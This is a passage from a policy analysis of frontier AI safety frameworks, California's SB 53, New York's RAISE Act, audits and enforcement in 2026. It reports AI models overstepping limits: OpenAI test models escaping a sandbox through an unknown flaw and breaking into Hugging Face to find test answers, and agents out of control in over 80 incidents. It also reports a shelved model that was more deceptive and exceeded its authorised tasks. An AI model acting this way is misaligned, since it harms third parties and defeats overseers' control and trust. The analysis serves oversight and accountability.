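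xAI's June 2026 framework has neither number. xAI promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. A model that answered 1 restricted question in 10 would have failed the December test, but under the June framework xAI could judge the risk acceptable after considering "all the available evidence".

xAI also removed the sentence about anonymous reports. It still has to provide a channel under SB 53, but the $1 million penalties don't cover that duty. Between December and June, a company that described such a channel and didn't provide it would have been breaking its framework. By deleting one sentence, xAI gave up an enforceable promise without changing its basic legal duty.

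xAI's June document contains no list of changes and no explanation for these deletions, although SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes.

Google DeepMind replaced its promise to "update" its framework at least once a year with a promise to "review" it. The new promise matches the statutory minimum and is probably sensible, since a yearly rewrite has little value in itself. Google's change log omits the new wording. It lists larger changes, such as the new governance section, but gives few reasons for them. According to the GovAI reviewer, version 3.1 of the framework was the first that Google published without a press release.

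The most important retreat was from pledges to pause. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn commitments to do so on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some justified this by pointing to competitors, making a pause depend on what others did. A company that pauses alone may just lose its lead to a less careful one, but a pledge that depends on rivals is much harder for outsiders to check, because they must judge several companies at once.

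According to the index, Anthropic's retreat came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under new commitments in the same policy, Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and will seek external review of those reports under certain conditions. The GovAI reviewer recommends this approach to Google as an example.

### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute published its fourth AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six subject areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The published grades are averages. These are the grades for the five companies with frameworks:

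| | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | F |

The other four companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France) received D- or F in both areas.

Three of the four indicators in the index's "governance and accountability" column deal with whistleblowing, and the fourth with the company's structure and mission. The index assesses who manages risk inside a company under "safety frameworks", where it is one of four indicators and has no separate published grade. Meta's D+ for governance and accountability therefore doesn't contradict the finding that Meta is clearer than Google about who makes release decisions. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but criticised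 the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

The written comments are more useful on how the companies make decisions. The Future of Life Institute reports that the companies' frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". It recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google appoint an executive risk officer. The institute couldn't determine which body at Google, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also wants OpenAI to evaluate a model's risks before its staff start using it widely.

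The reviewers also considered xAI's numerical limits effectively non-binding, because no procedure linked a failed test to a release decision. This seems slightly harsh, since xAI had called the limits its criteria for deployment. The grades predate the June framework, which removed the limits.

The graders may expect more of companies than other experts would. The institute campaigned for SB 1047, and one of the seven reviewers runs Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. Still, the GovAI reviewer, working separately, made much the same criticism of Google. xAI didn't answer the survey, so the seven reviewers had less evidence about its internal practices.

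METR's comparison of twelve policies identifies their common elements, and the GovAI review covers one framework and does not score it. Neither assesses whether a company follows what it wrote. Fortune (2026) reported one public dispute about this, in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised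 to do.

An outsider could work out OpenAI's usual process from its two frameworks. Staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. But the outsider couldn't tell at which step this model was stopped. The advisory group might have recommended against release and the leadership agreed. The leadership might have been more cautious than the group, or the board committee might have reversed a decision to release. These possibilities imply very different levels of power for OpenAI's safety staff.

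Jain's public role doesn't settle the matter, because the OpenAI framework gives no safety officer a veto and mentions a Head of Safety Systems only as someone who may propose changes to the document.

The standard that the model failed is also hard to identify. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, all of which involve deception. In the first tier, a model deceives people in narrow situations when someone prompts it to. In the second, it can reliably avoid detection across various tests. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably catch it.

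These tiers describe what a model can do, whereas the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra concern what it tended to do. If a model lied often but clumsily, that would be a good reason not to release it, even if it never reached the second tier. OpenAI's framework sets no limit on how often a model may deceive its users or exceed its instructions, and OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". The company standards that Jain mentioned must therefore be somewhere else or be a matter of judgement.

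For the same reason, an outsider can't tell whether the law required OpenAI to hold the model back. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. If GPT-6.1 Astra's risks exceeded those levels, releasing it would have broken the framework and exposed OpenAI to a penalty, but if the model was merely worse than OpenAI wanted, the company was free to release it. The published documents don't show that SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework had any effect, though the law's supporters would like to count the episode as a success for that duty.

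The records that might answer these questions are private. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but not when it shelves one. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, but doesn't promise to document why it rejected a model. If its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, California's Office of Emergency Services may have received a summary of the risks, but the public can't obtain that summary.

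Jain's statement has some legal weight. SB 53's ban on false statements gave OpenAI a reason to describe the decision accurately, though the company could also have said nothing.

The public has little need to examine this decision on its own, since it was a decision to be careful. But if OpenAI had released the model over the objections of its safety staff, outsiders would have relied mainly on the same two frameworks to understand how it made that decision. The public report on the model wouldn't necessarily have mentioned a disagreement, because the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't require the advisory group's approval.

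OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Without a public report on GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much the behaviour that stopped its release has improved in the later model.

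## Enforcement and new structural requirements in late 2026

During SB 53's first eleven months, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued one frontier developer over safety, and both reported legal grounds for the suit come from older laws. As of early December 2026, no penalty had been reported for departing from a frontier AI framework, though outsiders had publicly accused OpenAI of doing so within weeks of the law taking effect.

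### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the "High" rating triggered this promise and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

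OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. The company interprets it to mean that a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI set out this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. It has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

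That safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, also says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, but it didn't take the same precaution when it was unsure about the model's autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

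Bonta's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### What an enforcer would have to prove

Because SB 53 requires neither harm nor intent, the Attorney General would have to establish only three facts:

- the promise was part of the company's frontier AI framework on the day in question;
- it applied to this model and this decision;
- the company did not do what it had promised.

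The first has become harder to prove against OpenAI. In February, Nolan described the company's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. Between the two articles, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. A case over a step found only in the Preparedness Framework would now begin with an argument over whether that document counts under the law.

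The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute depends on the second. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If a judge treated frameworks the same way, companies would lose much of the benefit of vague drafting, but no court has ruled on this. A judge might equally hesitate to penalize a company for breaking a rule that two honest people could read differently.

To prove the third, the Attorney General needs the company's internal records. For Larch, the hypothetical developer that promised written approval from its head of safety, he would need the release date and the approval records. For GPT-5.3-Codex, he would need to know what the Safety Advisory Group saw and when. OpenAI's spokesperson said the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". If the group's papers showed that it never discussed autonomy, that statement might be easier to challenge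 than the framework itself, because SB 53 also bans materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk. But OpenAI would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

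California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law's provision on deceptive models excludes behaviour during an evaluation. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had handled SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

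Snow's answer dealt only with the duty to report incidents. An incident that a company doesn't have to report can still show that it broke its framework, and several experts thought this one did. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, both thought the models appeared to have reached that level. But Johnston acknowledged that the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough.

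OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition, but it promised a review overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. The attack also gave Johnston a new argument about the February dispute, that models able to work independently for days surely had long-range autonomy. This is a good reason to ask where the safeguards were in July, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

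The outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research did not cover the questions that matter most for internal governance. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI gave them access to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. Calvin praised their work but said it hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

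SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit by an auditor with access to unredacted material and a duty to assess internal controls, so OpenAI could not have excluded those questions. The auditor might still have arrived months too late to prevent anything. Senator Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta had been preparing for such cases since the winter. In February he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He was then investigating xAI, whose chatbot had produced sexual images of people without their consent. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover those images.

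After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and served the company with a subpoena, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had disclosed only 27. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations.

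The older law has advantages for him. It lets a court order OpenAI to change its practices, which SB 53 doesn't expressly provide for, and he doesn't have to identify a specific statement in a framework that the company failed to follow. It also prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it, though no such claim appears in Xinhua's account.

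The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, faces $2,500 per violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. It would take 200 violations by both defendants to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. Bonta is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

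Bonta has another way to enforce internal governance at OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The requirement is prescriptive but binds only OpenAI. If the committee skipped a model, Bonta could cite the agreement without arguing about what OpenAI wrote in its framework.

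Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more optimistic. It describes a law that lets companies design their own practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The first year fits the warning better. A watchdog reading public documents made the February complaint, and the July incident came to light because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Even the Carnegie report treats some basic matters as unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be.

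### New York's preparations

New York's new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will collect registrations and incident reports. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, will bring the cases. She announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

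The public won't see most of what DIGIT receives, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. That could help an Attorney General elsewhere who suspects a breach but has no specialist office.

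Section 1429 of the RAISE Act probably lets DIGIT demand more detail about who approves releases. DIGIT could also use it to make a company that has hired an outside auditor report what the auditor found, though the company wouldn't have to hire one. The section doesn't require the office to adopt any rules.

New York case law also limits DIGIT's rulemaking. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking rules, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue. A developer could cite that case against a rule requiring a safety officer, since the legislature passed such a requirement and then repealed it. The argument would be much weaker against a rule on how detailed companies' governance descriptions must be, because the final law already requires companies to describe their governance "in detail" and DIGIT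 would only be explaining that phrase.

In September, Governor Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reports. This resembles SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. DIGIT could probably make companies publish whether they have a kill switch and who may use it, but the state would need a new law to make them build one.

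StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a legislative proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors, more authority for regulators to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limits on computing power.

### Audits and safety teams return

In 2024 and 2025, companies fought the audit clause harder than any other. It reappeared in several places in the second half of 2026.

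| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Binding | Closest part of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | signed in September; first deadline 31 December | no | outside audit; designated senior personnel, though as a team |
| Illinois SB 315 | signed in July; audits from 2028 | yes | yearly outside audit |
| California SB 813 | bill from the 2025–26 session, which has ended | no | outside audit, but optional |
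| New York's RAISE Act 2.0 | proposal | no | yearly outside audit, with licensed auditors |
| California's new bills | introduced on 7 December | no | outside audit |

#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, they and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that minimum standards for internal safety controls are due by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a review by each company's board is also due that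 month.

The accord covers more of a company's structure than SB 53 does, but Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding", and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Forming a safety team also doesn't make a designated person responsible. If Larch formed a team of twelve and the head of product overruled it, an investigator could interview all twelve and find that none of them was responsible for the decision.

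The auditor's job also differs from the one in SB 1047. An auditor who monitors model safety might never ask who approved a release or whether senior staff had real authority. The METR and Redwood investigation showed how much a company can exclude when it sets the terms itself, so the January standards will matter more than the hiring deadline.

State law could make some of these promises enforceable. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that its auditor reviews every major release, skipping a review would break California law. A company that publicly claimed to have an auditor but didn't could also face a penalty for making a false statement about how it manages risk. A company could avoid both kinds of liability by leaving the auditor out of its framework and saying little in public.

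#### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

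Most of the Illinois law's text follows SB 53 and the final RAISE Act. Besides the audit, it adds stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

That reading is a little generous, because the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This requirement is closer to the audit clause that California dropped from SB 53 in September 2025 than to the one in SB 1047, though it starts two years earlier than the SB 53 clause would have. If Larch's framework requires written approval for each release, the auditor can ask for the signatures. But if the framework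 promises only "appropriate governance", the auditor has little to test, and a clean audit could make that promise look better than it is.

Even so, the audit fixes a weakness found in California's law, under which nobody looks at the files until someone suspects a breach. Each year from 2028, an outside auditor will examine the companies that Illinois covers. The politics had also changed. The NYU centre describes fierce lobbying against the bill by the technology industry, but says Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of it.

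#### California's SB 813 and the December bills

SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers voluntarily. The original text offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Newsom's deadline for signing bills from the 2025–26 session, including SB 813, passed on 30 September, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes. The bill seems not to have become law, since Ziosi was still urging California in November to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

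OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to toughen it in August 2026. It wanted the law to require companies to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, because safety staff, technology and review committees are expensive. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so this objection matters only if legislators also lower that threshold.

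On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, with Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as co-author. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been originally. On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers want independent auditors inside the companies. An on-site auditor could learn of a missed approval within days, while one who visits yearly might not find it until months after the release.

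Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, goes well beyond governance requirements. Mowshowitz reports that it would set minimum spending on safety and security, limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, and delay their use of new models for that research. The spending minimum would guarantee resources for safety staff, which SB 1047 did not, but it would not give them a say in release decisions.

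Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of these bills. Wiener predicted in early 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

### Federal override

By early December 2026, no federal effort had overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The December 2025 executive order could not override them by itself. Congress rejected a first proposal to ban state AI regulation, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed a second attempt through the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta also objected when the Federal Communications Commission began to explore overriding state laws (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

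The Hugging Face attack led to new calls for federal regulation. A bipartisan group in Congress has drafted the Great American AI Act, which would require leading developers to disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent safety testing.

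The effect of an override on governance clauses would depend on what replaced the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which makes them the part most likely to survive in a federal law. Audits have much less support. If Congress adopted SB 53's text as the national standard and barred states from adding to it, companies would still have to publish their frameworks and follow them, but Illinois would lose its audit requirement, possibly before the first audit in 2028.
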